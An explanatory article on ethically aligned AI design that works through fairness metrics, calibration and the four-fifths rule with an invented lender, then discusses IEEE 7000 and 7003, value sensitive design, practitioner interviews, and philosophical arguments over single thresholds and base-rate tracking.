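# Ethically aligned AI design: what it would mean to make systems accurate, fair and equitable in practice

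## What is being judged, and the measures used to judge it

Ethically aligned design is the practice of building artificial intelligence so that it serves stated human values. Much of the work concerns systems that help decide things such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a visit from a welfare inspector. People want these systems to be accurate, fair and equitable, but each of those words has more than one meaning, and a system can do well by one meaning and fail by another.

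The phrase "ethically aligned design" comes from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a draft that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body with over 400,000 members, opened to public comment on 13 December 2016. It was meant to advance public discussion of how intelligent machines can be "aligned to moral values and ethical principles that prioritize human wellbeing". A second draft followed in December 2017, and the first edition came out in 2019 with eight general principles, beginning with human rights. The 2016 draft included among its open problems "moral overload", which arises because a system usually has to satisfy many norms at once and those norms may conflict.

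People who call a system ethically aligned have different norms in mind, and these norms conflict. Some look at whether the design team consulted the right people, weighed the harms and recorded its choices. Others hold that a fair system is an accurate one, which judges everybody on the best evidence available. Many technical researchers instead study whether errors and benefits fall equally on different groups. Advocates of equity want to know whether a system helps people who started out worse off. Since chatbots and other general-purpose models arrived, a growing number of people use the term to mean that a model behaves well across whatever tasks its users bring to it.

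Most of the quarrels among these views turn on a handful of ratios, all of which come out of the same simple machinery.

### From past data to a decision

Suppose a lender wants help choosing borrowers. It starts with records of past customers' incomes, debts and credit histories, and whether each customer repaid. Repayment is the target, or label, which is the recorded outcome the system learns to predict. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that connect the rest of the data to the target. The system then gives each new applicant a score, which is an estimate of their chance of repaying. The lender picks a threshold and lends only to applicants who score above it.

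Someone has to choose which outcome a system predicts, and the system can predict that outcome very accurately while missing what people care about. For example, whether a loan is repaid within two years is easy to record, but the lender may care about profit, and a regulator may care about whether borrowers end up in trouble.

The threshold is also a choice, and it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a lender earns *g* on a loan that a customer repays and loses *l* on a default. Lending to someone whose chance of repayment is *p* earns *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average, which is above zero when *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). The threshold is therefore 50% if a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, and 80% if it costs four times as much. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan,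 makes the general point that a threshold of 50% is best only when the two kinds of error are equally bad.

The chapter also flags an assumption that is easy to miss. The standard mathematics supposes that a prediction has no influence on the outcome. Often it has: a school that predicts a student will drop out may step in, and the student stays. Lending has a related trouble, since a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. (The example below simply stipulates the answer for everybody.)

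Often one organisation (the provider) builds the system and another (the deployer) uses it, so the people who chose the target may never meet the people who set the threshold.

Discrimination law restricts decisions based on certain traits that define groups, such as race, sex or disability. These traits are called protected attributes. Deleting a protected attribute from the data does not remove the information, because other variables, called proxies, can also carry it. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such clue reveals little about anybody, but a whole browsing history contains many of them, and together they can identify a person's gender fairly well.

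### One lender, two groups

Suppose the lender scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 would repay, and in group B, 300 would. In both groups, the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 480 | 240 |
| Would repay, refused | 120 | 60 |
| Would not repay, approved | 80 | 140 |
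| Would not repay, refused | 320 | 560 |
| **All approved** | **560** | **380** |
| **All applicants** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

Each of the usual measures of a yes-or-no decision is one number in this table divided by another. The measures differ mostly in their denominators.

| Measure | What to divide | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Would repay ÷ all applicants | 60% | 30% |
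| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all applicants | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly approved ÷ all who would not repay | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | Wrongly refused ÷ all who would repay | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | Approved and would repay ÷ all approved | 85.7% | 63.2% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly approved ÷ all approved | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| False positive share | Wrongly approved ÷ all applicants | 8% | 14% |
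| Selection rate | All approved ÷ all applicants | 56% | 38% |
| Impact ratio | Selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1.00 | 0.68 |

A defender of this lender can point out that its accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate are equal across the groups, so a good borrower in group B has exactly the same chance of a loan as one in group A. A critic can reply that approved applicants in group B default far more often and that group B gets about two-thirds as many loans. Both are right about the numbers. "Group fairness" means equality between groups in some stated rate, so we can't judge whether the lender meets that standard until someone specifies the rate.

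The difference comes entirely from the base rate. If a group's base rate is *p*, the lender correctly approves 0.8*p* of the group and wrongly approves 0.2(1 − *p*). The selection rate is the sum of the two, and the positive predictive value is 0.8*p* divided by that sum. With a base rate of 0.6, the predictive value is 0.48/0.56, or 85.7%. With a base rate of 0.3, it is 0.24/0.38, or 63.2%. The lender makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, but a larger share of group B would default, so the lender wrongly approves a larger share of that group.

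The same conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable predictions was behind the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. A mathematical result now known as the impossibility theorem shows that the conflict is general and does not depend on the numbers chosen here.

Accuracy can be misleading even before fairness is considered. If the lender refused everybody in group B, it would be right about the 700 who would default and wrong about the other 300. This rule would be 70% accurate while using no information about any applicant and making no loans. The rarer an outcome, the more misleading accuracy becomes. *Classification* mentions a rule that predicts nobody will die in traffic next year, which would be highly accurate for any given person but useless for assessing risk.

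The measures that count wrongful approvals are easy to mix up because they divide by different totals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, for example, defines the false positive rate as the wrongly selected out of everyone selected, which is the false discovery rate. In the lending example, that definition would change the two groups' rates from 20% each to 14.3% and 36.8%, so a tool that passes the test of equal false positive rates would appear to fail it. The false positive share, which divides wrongful approvals by everyone in the group, causes similar trouble. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group who would default, so it is 8% in one group (20% of 40%) and 14% in the other (20% of 70%), even though the lender treats defaulters in both groups alike.

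### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is best known from US employment law. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), give a rule of thumb for hiring and promotion. If the selection rate for a racial, ethnic or sex group is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's ratio of 0.68 would be below that threshold. To reach 0.8, the lender would have to approve 448 of the group's members, 68 more than it does.

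The guidelines do not cover lending, so the ratio is only a benchmark here. Even for employers, it is evidence, not proof. A smaller gap may count against an employer if it is statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. If a firm hires four of five men and three of five women, its ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 1. An employer whose test has an adverse impact can also defend the test through validation, which means showing with evidence that it predicts or measures job performance.

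After fifty years, the guidelines may soon be rescinded. The US government's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the EEOC's regulations on validation studies and affirmative action are unlawful. The Justice Department summarised the opinion as finding that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, and that an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable or useful, or serves a valid business purpose. In July the National Law Review reported that the federal agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

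Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would leave the underlying law in place. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it falls harder on one group, whatever the employer intended. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991 and that only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove it. Employers would still face liability but would no longer have the familiar framework. Anyone could still calculate the ratio, since it is simple arithmetic.

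### A score can be right when the decisions look uneven

Unlike the measures so far, calibration describes the scores behind decisions. Scores are calibrated if 70% of the people who score 70% turn out to have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other score. Calibration within groups means this holds for each group separately, so 70% of the people in group A who score 70% repay, and the same is true in group B.

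Scores can be calibrated within each group and still have positive predictive values that differ between groups. Suppose the lender's scores take only four values.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 480 | 432 | 40 | 36 |
| 60% | 80 | 48 | 340 | 204 |
| 30% | 400 | 120 | 200 | 60 |
| 0% | 40 | 0 | 420 | 0 |

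In both groups, each score matches the share of people with that score who repay. A 50% threshold for everyone gives the same results as the lender in the first table, with 560 approvals in group A and 380 in group B, and predictive values of 85.7% and 63.2%. The predictive value is the average score of everyone above the threshold. Most of those people score 90% in group A and 60% in group B, so group B's average is lower even though its scores are just as accurate.

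If defaults become more expensive for the lender and it raises the threshold to 80%, only the applicants with a score of 90% get loans, 480 in group A and 40 in group B. The predictive values are now equal, at 90% each, but the lender refuses 28% of the good borrowers in group A and 88% of those in group B, and the impact ratio drops from 0.68 to 0.08. The data, the target and the scores are the same as before, yet the groups are now equal on an almost entirely different set of measures. A claim that "the model is fair" is therefore incomplete without the threshold at which someone tested it.

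*Classification* stresses that calibration holds for the group of people who share a score and doesn't establish anything definite about any one of them. An applicant with a score of 60%, for example, will either repay or not.

### "Positive" is not always good news

In the tables, a positive decision is a loan, which applicants want. A false positive is someone who gets a loan and then defaults. The person wronged by an error is a false negative, a good borrower whom the lender refuses. In other systems a positive decision is a burden, as when a model selects welfare applications for investigation. The people wronged there are false positives, honest claimants who face an inquiry.

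Many lenders predict default rather than repayment, which swaps the labels but need not change any decisions. A good borrower who is refused then counts as a false positive, and positive predictive value becomes the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, which is 72.7% in group A (320 of 440) and 90.3% in group B (560 of 620). Positive predictions are therefore more reliable for group B under this labelling, although they are more reliable for group A when the lender predicts repayment. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

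The meaning of an impact ratio also depends on what people are being selected for. In hiring, a ratio below 0.8 marks a group that is losing out, but when people are selected for investigation, a low ratio means that the group is investigated less often.

### Equal treatment, equal outcomes and equity

A lender that uses a 50% threshold for everybody offers equal treatment, because two people with the same score get the same answer. This is close to the narrow view of equality of opportunity described in *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the same textbook. On that view, people who are similar at the time of the decision should be treated similarly.

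Equal outcomes would mean equal selection rates, which the lender could reach by approving 180 more people in group B. If it chose them from those who score 30%, about 54 would repay and 126 would default. If it ignored scores and chose from everyone it had refused, about 17 would repay and 163 would default. The selection rates would be equal either way. The lender could also equalize the rates, at 38%, by approving 180 fewer people in group A, starting with the lowest scores. That would turn away 138 people who would have repaid, without benefiting anyone in group B.

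That last case shows how equity differs from equality. Equity concerns who ends up better or worse off, given that people start from unequal positions. Cutting loans to group A makes outcomes equal but does nothing for equity, unless group A's advantage was itself the harm. Approving 180 more people in group B might improve equity or worsen it. The 54 who repay may use the loan to buy a car or take a course, but the 126 who default may end up with debts and a ruined credit record, worse off than if the lender had refused them.

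Equity also requires asking why the base rates are 60% and 30%, which the lender's tables cannot show. Suppose that lenders denied mortgages to the parents of group B, so its members now have less savings to fall back on when they lose a job. *Relative notions of fairness* sets out an argument that discrimination is wrong because it compounds injustice. On this argument, a decision maker who ignores where a difference came from may give people a worse decision because they have already been harmed. The objection applies even if the scores are perfectly calibrated and the defaults are real. The chapter also describes a middle view of equality of opportunity, under which decision makers should treat people who now look different as if they were alike when the difference comes from past injustice or misfortune. Its broad view goes further and holds that society should be arranged so that people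 of similar ability and ambition can achieve similar outcomes.

A lender that took the middle view might lower the threshold for group B. One that took equity seriously might well keep the threshold and change the loan, offering smaller sums, lower interest or a payment holiday after a job loss, so that more of group B could repay. A system that can only approve or reject applications can't offer these changes. Judging them would require information about applicants' circumstances before the decision and how they fared afterwards, which a table of approvals and repayments doesn't include.

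## The view that ethics is a matter of how a system is designed

Before the lender scored any applicants, its staff chose a target, a set of data and a threshold, and someone decided whether to compare groups A and B. On one view of ethical AI, we should judge the system by these choices. Under this view, a system is ethically aligned if its builders found out whom it would affect, asked what those people valued, settled conflicts openly and built the result into the product.

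The case for this view starts with the fact that people want different things from the same system. In lending, applicants want loans, investors want their money back, a regulator wants fewer people in debt, and privacy campaigners want the lender to hold less data. There is no ranking of these wishes that everyone accepts. A low impact ratio also means something different in hiring than in welfare investigations, so a rule that fixed one measure for every system would be wrong for many of them. A professional body can still ask every builder to find the relevant values, rank them, build them in, and keep a record that an outsider can follow.

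A procedure is also easier to check than an outcome. An auditor can find out fairly quickly whether the lender spoke to anyone it had refused, considered other thresholds and wrote down its reasons, whereas people can argue for years about whether a 50% threshold is fair to group B. Similarly, appeal judges can tell whether the defence was allowed to call its witnesses, even though they may not know whether the defendant is guilty. Acting early also saves work, because a system's target is much easier to change at the start of a project than after a year of building on it.

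### Eight principles, and what they leave open

The first edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* sets out eight general principles for systems of every kind, from care robots to medical diagnosis software. The right-hand column below applies each one to the lender.

| Principle | What the IEEE asks for | What the lender might do |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect internationally recognised rights | Check for discrimination |
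| Well-being | Make increased well-being a primary measure of success | Find out whether borrowers end up better off |
| Data agency | Let people access and share their data securely | Show applicants their own records |
| Effectiveness | Give evidence that the system works and suits its purpose | Publish how often its predictions come true |
| Transparency | Make the basis of any decision discoverable | Keep the data behind each score |
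| Accountability | Provide an unambiguous rationale for every decision | Give a reason for each refusal |
| Awareness of misuse | Guard against misuse | Stop the sales team from targeting people in debt |
| Competence | Specify the skills that operators need | Train loan officers to read scores |

None of the eight principles has fairness or equity in its name, though both ideas are in the background. The IEEE includes "social fairness" in its definition of "ethical", and its human rights principle cites the United Nations conventions against discrimination by race and sex. The well-being principle comes closest to equity, with its warning that a system can be legal, profitable and safe without doing people any good. But a lender could raise its borrowers' average well-being while the poorest of them lost out.

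Of the IEEE's principles, effectiveness is the closest to accuracy. Under this principle, builders should define metrics that show whether a system meets its objectives and stays within its "risk tolerances", and should make the results easy for users and regulators to obtain. They should also report the uncertainty in figures that come from a sample. The lender's false positive rate is 20% in both groups, but it is based on only 400 people who would default in group A and 700 in group B. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 16% to 24% and from about 17% to 23%, and the lender can't rule out an underlying gap of almost five percentage points. Under the principle, the lender should report this uncertainty, but the IEEE doesn't specify how large a gap is too large, or whether false positive rates are the right thing to compare.

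The principles also give little basis for distinguishing the lender with a 50% threshold, which approves 380 people in group B, from the one with an 80% threshold, which approves 40. Both can publish their metrics, explain their refusals and train their staff. Someone could object to the stricter lender on human rights grounds, but they would have to decide for themselves when a gap between groups amounts to discrimination.

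### One value, traced to a requirement

Principles this general don't tell engineers how to build software, so the IEEE wrote a standard for putting them into practice. IEEE's *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021), usually called IEEE 7000, is for organisations of any size and covers the stages from first concept to development. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) later adopted it as part of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Suppose the lender follows the standard, and one of the values it identifies is "no one should be refused a loan for irrelevant reasons".

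The team starts with the context of use by writing what engineers call a concept of operations, a description of who will use the system, on whom and for what. People will apply online, the system will estimate their chance of repaying within two years, and a loan officer will be able to overrule it. An officer who can overrule the system can also turn someone down for an irrelevant reason, so a requirement that covered only the software would miss part of the problem.

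The next step involves the stakeholders, the people with an interest in how the system behaves. The standard's abstract refers to "selected stakeholders", and it matters a lot who selects them. The lender can most easily reach the 940 applicants who got loans. The 1,060 it refused are harder to find but can say more about refusals. People who never applied because they expected a refusal don't appear in its records.

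The team then asks these people what they value and what they fear. A man whom the lender turned down after he had moved house three times says people should not be rejected for irrelevant reasons. The finance director wants fewer defaults, and others want the lender to collect less data. These values conflict, because the lender can't check whether past addresses are acting as a proxy for group membership without collecting more data, on who belongs to which group. Managers and engineers therefore have to rank the values, in open communication with the stakeholders. They might put relevance above small gains in accuracy, and allow group data for testing only.

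From the ranked values, the team derives ethical value requirements, which state what each value demands in this setting. Here it might be that the lender refuses applicants only on grounds that bear on their ability to repay, and tells them what the grounds were. Engineers can turn that into system requirements:

- The model uses only inputs from an approved list.
- An input joins the list only if it improves predictions for applicants the model has not seen, and somebody can explain its connection with repayment.
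- The system stores, with every refusal, the factors that lowered the score most.
- An officer who overrules an approval has to give a reason from the same list.

Finally, the team records the links between all of these, which engineers call traceability. If a developer two years later wants to add browsing history, they can trace the approved list back to the man who had moved house and see what the rule was meant to protect.

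This improves on what teams often start with. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) quotes a requirement that a loan system must treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background", and points out that developers would not know how to measure or enforce it. The requirement is arguably also mistaken, because lenders have to judge applicants mostly on their financial background.

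Still, the whole trail depends on the word "irrelevant", which the steps do not define. The finance director might call a reason irrelevant only if it doesn't help to predict repayment. On that reading, the lender has done little wrong, because its scores are calibrated in both groups. The man who had moved house might also rule out anything unrelated to an applicant's own conduct, such as how much their parents saved. The lender would then have to drop a variable that does predict repayment, and different people would get loans. Two lenders could follow every step, settle on different readings and treat the same applicant differently, each with a complete trail from value to code. ISO/IEC/IEEE acknowledge that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy.

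### A record of bias

A companion standard, IEEE 7003-2024, deals specifically with bias. The IEEE (2025) published it in January 2025, after seven years of work. It centres on what the working group calls a bias profile, which a team maintains as it develops the system. In its profile, the lender would record the groups at risk, the measures it chose, the gaps it will tolerate and its test results.

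The working group separates "productive bias", which guides a prediction or decision, from harmful bias, which contributes to systemic inequality. A lending model, for example, is supposed to favour people who will repay. But the same gap in approval rates can be both productive and harmful. The lender approves fewer people in group B because it prefers people who repay, and anyone who traces the base rates to past injustice will still call the gap harmful. The profile requires the team to record which kind of bias it considers the gap to be.

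The standard includes criteria for choosing the validation data that a team uses to check for bias. Choosing this data is difficult for a real lender, which has no outcomes for the people it refused. It could work out the false discovery rate, which needs only approved applicants, but not the false positive or false negative rate. It would also know less about group B, because it refused more of that group's members. A profile that reported equal error rates without explaining where the missing outcomes came from would be misleading.

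The standard also includes guidelines on application boundaries, the uses for which the builders designed and validated an algorithm. If the lender tested its model on two-year personal loans and a branch starts using the scores for small businesses, the tests in the profile no longer apply. This matters most when the provider and the deployer are different organisations, because the deployer may not know the boundaries. The standard also suggests ways to manage users' expectations so that they don't, for example, mistake correlation for causation. A loan officer who notices that people who move frequently are more likely to default might advise an applicant not to move, assuming that this would make repayment easier.

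In *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, an announcement from the research institute Horizon, working group chair Ansgar Koene said that the standard would provide the accountability needed to show that algorithms are free of negative bias against protected groups. That claim seems too strong, because a bias profile can show what a team looked for, in which data, and what it found, but can't rule out kinds of bias that nobody measured.

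### Values from interviews and values from a list

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, had designers asking people about their values well before the IEEE standards. Raper and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *EKIP*, describe it as a series of interviews with stakeholders and users, whose answers then inform the design. They object that no number of interviews will capture everybody's values, and that the values they do capture may conflict. Conflicting values have to be ranked, and without strict oversight the result may be no more than "a series of prejudices". IEEE 7000 partly answers this objection by including a ranking step, but the ranking is still whatever the participants decide.

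Ethics by design avoids part of that problem by fixing the values in advance. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) presents a version for researchers seeking European Union funding. (Dainow was also on the IEEE 7000 working group.) It lists six principles: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. Developers turn these principles into requirements, which they should treat like any others. They then turn the requirements into tasks and fit them into their existing development method at six phases, from setting objectives to testing.

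This approach is stricter than IEEE 7000 in places. A project should not go ahead if the system's aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles. Dainow and Brey also say that a system that approves personal loans must be able to explain each decision in a form that people can read, whereas one that manages appointments has less need to. This requirement could rule out some kinds of model, since Dainow and Brey warn that certain deep learning techniques may be a poor choice where transparency matters.

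On fairness, however, the guidance states that people should not be "advantaged or disadvantaged undeservedly", and that this does not require identical outcomes. The word "undeservedly" helps the lender hardly more than "irrelevant" did. An applicant from group B with no family savings did nothing to deserve a low score, but the score may still be correct. The guidance is also optional. The European Commission asked for it, but a disclaimer states that it isn't official EU guidance.

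Raper and Coeckelbergh argue that these approaches leave a "methodological gap". Developers have principles to aim at, advice to start early and audits to check the result, but little guidance on how to build the system. They propose drawing requirements from workshops with the people affected. In their example, a patient explains that their diet varies from day to day, so a tool for predicting diabetes must allow for variable diets. The developer decides how the tool should do so. That may be good enough for diets, but when the requirement is fairness, how to meet it is what people disagree about.

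### Does anyone have to follow the process?

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Much of AI ethics takes its principles from medicine, where they are supported by a shared aim of helping the patient, a long professional tradition, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and regulators who can end a doctor's career. AI developers have little of this. A developer who puts fairness last breaks no professional oath, and usually answers to an employer whose interests may differ from those of the people the system is used to judge.

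A related charge is ethics washing, in which a firm advertises its ethical efforts to improve its image or head off regulation without changing its products. The process view is especially open to this charge because a process produces paperwork that a firm can show to outsiders. The lender could hold workshops on irrelevant reasons, file the minutes and leave its model unchanged. Use of the IEEE's standards is also "wholly voluntary", as ISO/IEC/IEEE put it, and following one does not by itself amount to complying with the law.

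Interviews with developers give these worries some support. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), an early study, drew on 21 interviews from 2021 at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews and fairness in 10. The interviewers had asked for the three or four principles most relevant to each person's work, so people who didn't mention fairness were not necessarily neglecting it, especially at an agency that does a lot of work on agriculture and the environment.

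Boufaied and colleagues asked more directly what happens when fairness conflicts with other goals. They interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries, and did not mention fairness in the recruitment messages to avoid attracting people who already cared about it.

| When fairness competes with ... | What practitioners described | Number of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, usability and deadlines | Fairness plays no part in the decision | 16 |
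| | Fairness is negotiable | 6 |
| | Fairness is a core value | 4 |
| Product features | Features come first | 16 |
| | Fairness comes first or equal | 5 |
| | Nobody considers fairness | 3 |
| | It depends on the feature | 2 |

One participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another thought a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Ten said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements, and eleven had no techniques for promoting fairness. Only two or three used explicit fairness metrics (the paper gives three in one table and two in another).

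The counts are not estimates for the industry. Several participants worked in areas such as wireless communication or remote sensing, where there may be no obvious groups of people to compare. Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences by role, seniority or region, and infer that the problem is "structural and industry-wide". But their sample included only six junior and six senior people, so they would probably have missed a difference by seniority unless it was very large.

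Defenders of the process view can also cite the interviews in their support. Most of these teams had never had a careful process, so they had not seen one fail. One software developer said there had been no trade-off with fairness because fairness had not been a requirement. A data science manager said that fairness would lose out unless it was explicitly framed as a product requirement. The purpose of IEEE 7000 is to turn values into requirements, so on this reading the interviews show why developers need it.

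However, the same manager already had most of what a process view would recommend: a dedicated document for fairness requirements, planning templates that put fairness on the agenda, and several explicit metrics. Boufaied and colleagues still count this manager among the 16 for whom fairness dropped out of the decision, in this case because of deadlines. This single case suggests that documenting a value won't protect it if nobody has the authority to delay a release.

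The better versions of the process view allow for this. The IEEE notes in the scope of IEEE 7000 that top executives' commitment is important for balancing a project's time and budget against long-term values. Dainow and Brey want an organisation to name the people responsible for ethics and give them the authority to enforce their decisions. Some organisations act on what they find. A few of the practitioners said that they extend deadlines when they can't vouch for fairness, and Amsterdam's city government dropped a welfare-screening model after a pilot. Where executives lack that commitment, pressure has to come from customers who won't buy without a bias profile or regulators who can demand to see one.

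## The view that an accurate system is a fair one

The lender's finance director would call a reason irrelevant only if it did not help to predict repayment. The director has a commercial interest in this view, but it is also a theory of fairness. On this theory, a lender is fair when it judges each applicant on the best evidence it can get and applies the same threshold to everyone. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying should get the same answer whichever group they belong to.

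Many familiar injustices fit this account. A loan officer who marks people down for their accent uses bad evidence, and one who demands a higher income from women uses two thresholds. Both cost the lender money by turning away people who would have repaid. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, which means giving up profit to avoid dealing with certain people.

The account also needs calibration, because a single threshold treats people alike only if the same score corresponds to the same likelihood of the outcome in every group. Suppose a score of 60% corresponded to a 60% chance of repaying in group A but a 40% chance in group B. A lender with a 50% threshold would then approve people in group B whose real chance was 40%, and refuse people in group A with the same chance. Long (2020) argues on these grounds in *Fairness in machine learning* that miscalibrated scores amount to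 inappropriate thresholds, so calibration is necessary for a fair procedure, though not sufficient.

### The case for a single threshold

The mathematical argument comes from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), who ask in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* which defendants a court should detain before trial if it wants to prevent violent crime but also counts detention as a cost. Let *p* be a defendant's chance of committing a violent crime if released, and *c* the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. If the court would detain two people to prevent one crime, *c* is 0.5. Each detention prevents *p* crimes on average and costs *c*, so its net benefit is *p* − *c*. The court therefore does best if it detains everyone whose *p* is above *c*, whatever their race, and nobody else.

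Any rule that doesn't detain the riskiest defendants first must hold somebody who is less risky than somebody it releases. Swapping the two would prevent more crime without detaining more people. A court that also wants equal detention rates, or equal false positive rates, across racial groups will usually have to give up some safety. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule under either constraint sets a separate risk threshold for each racial group, so one defendant can be detained while an equally risky defendant from another group is released.

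"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimated the effects of fairness constraints from the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, comparing rules that each detained 30% of them. When black and white defendants were detained at equal rates, 17% of the detainees were people whom a single risk threshold would have released, and violent crime by released defendants was 9% higher than under that threshold. With equal false positive rates, the figures were 14% and 7%. But the single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. All of these figures rely on arrests as the record of crime.

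Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) add in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that using the same threshold for all groups can be best for each group, if the harms and benefits of a decision stay mostly within the group. Lending can be such a case. Borrowers who default bear much of the harm themselves, so a lower threshold for group B could leave that group worse off overall.

The argument assumes that a given mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds may be reasonable where this is false, for example if detention does more social damage when the defendant is black. They make similar allowances for a lender that can't afford to fund every qualified borrower, and for decisions whose value depends on what happens to other people. These concessions are large, because a loan may do far more for someone with no savings than for someone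 with rich parents, and then there is no mathematical reason to hold both to the same threshold.

### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) defends a related position without appealing to costs. He looks for a predictor that nobody could call unfair, then checks which measures of group fairness it meets.

Each person in the example receives a weighted coin at random and goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin has a label giving its chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and no other method would predict better on average.

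Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates. Ten people in each room then get heads, so the base rates are equal, but the rooms differ on all ten of the other measures Hedden considers.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
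| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Correct predictions of tails ÷ all predictions of tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
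| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The gaps arise because the coins in room A are heavily weighted and easy to predict, while those in room B are close to even. Only calibration within groups is satisfied, since people with a label of 0.75 get heads 75% of the time in either room. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten measures is necessary for fairness. The same holds if we replace the coins with loan applicants and assign them to rooms at random. How they came by their incomes may be unjust, but a calibrated predictor is not unfair to anyone for being in room B.

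Critics reply that races are not much like rooms. Hedden grants that rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how coins land, but points out that one clear counterexample is enough to show that a measure isn't necessary for fairness. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a response by Eleonora Viganò and colleagues, who hold that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. The evidence also differs, because a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of heads, whereas a lender estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from what other people did. The example shows that equal error rates can't be a condition of fairness for every predictor, but it doesn't settle whether they should be a condition for predictors that sort people by race and are used to decide who goes to jail.

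Hedden's conclusion also applies only to predictions, and a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. Hedden compares this to a city that charges drivers at rush hour and worries about the effect on the poor. The city could keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. Likewise, a lender might keep its scores and change its thresholds, or a government might address the reasons why base rates differ. If nobody can or will do these things, Hedden thinks there can be good reason to modify or drop even a fair predictor.

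Some philosophers would drop even calibration as a requirement of fairness. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

### Tracking base rates

In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed a different condition, base-rate tracking. Eva (2024) restates it in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* as the condition that the difference between two groups' average scores should equal the difference between their base rates. The invented lender passes because its average scores, 60% in group A and 30% in group B, match the groups' base rates. If it gave group B an average of 20%, it would treat the groups as more different than they are.

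Base rate tracking is a weaker demand than calibration. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that scores calibrated within groups always track base rates, but that scores can track base rates without being calibrated. In one example, everyone in one group scores 5/6 and everyone in the other scores 1/2, while the base rates are 2/3 and 1/3. Both scores are too high by a sixth, so neither is calibrated, but the gap between them still matches the gap between the base rates.

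Eva thinks the weaker demand is sometimes the better one. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) reproduces Eva's example of an algorithm that assigns drivers a 5% risk if their credit is good and a 10% risk if it is bad. Young drivers have a true risk of 3.75% whatever their credit, while old drivers have a true risk of 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad. The algorithm is not calibrated, because a score of 5% corresponds to different true risks for young and old drivers. But if the four groups are equally large, young and old drivers have the same average risk and the same average score, so Eva judges the algorithm fair to both age groups. Hu replies that this is little consolation to an old driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a riskier young driver.

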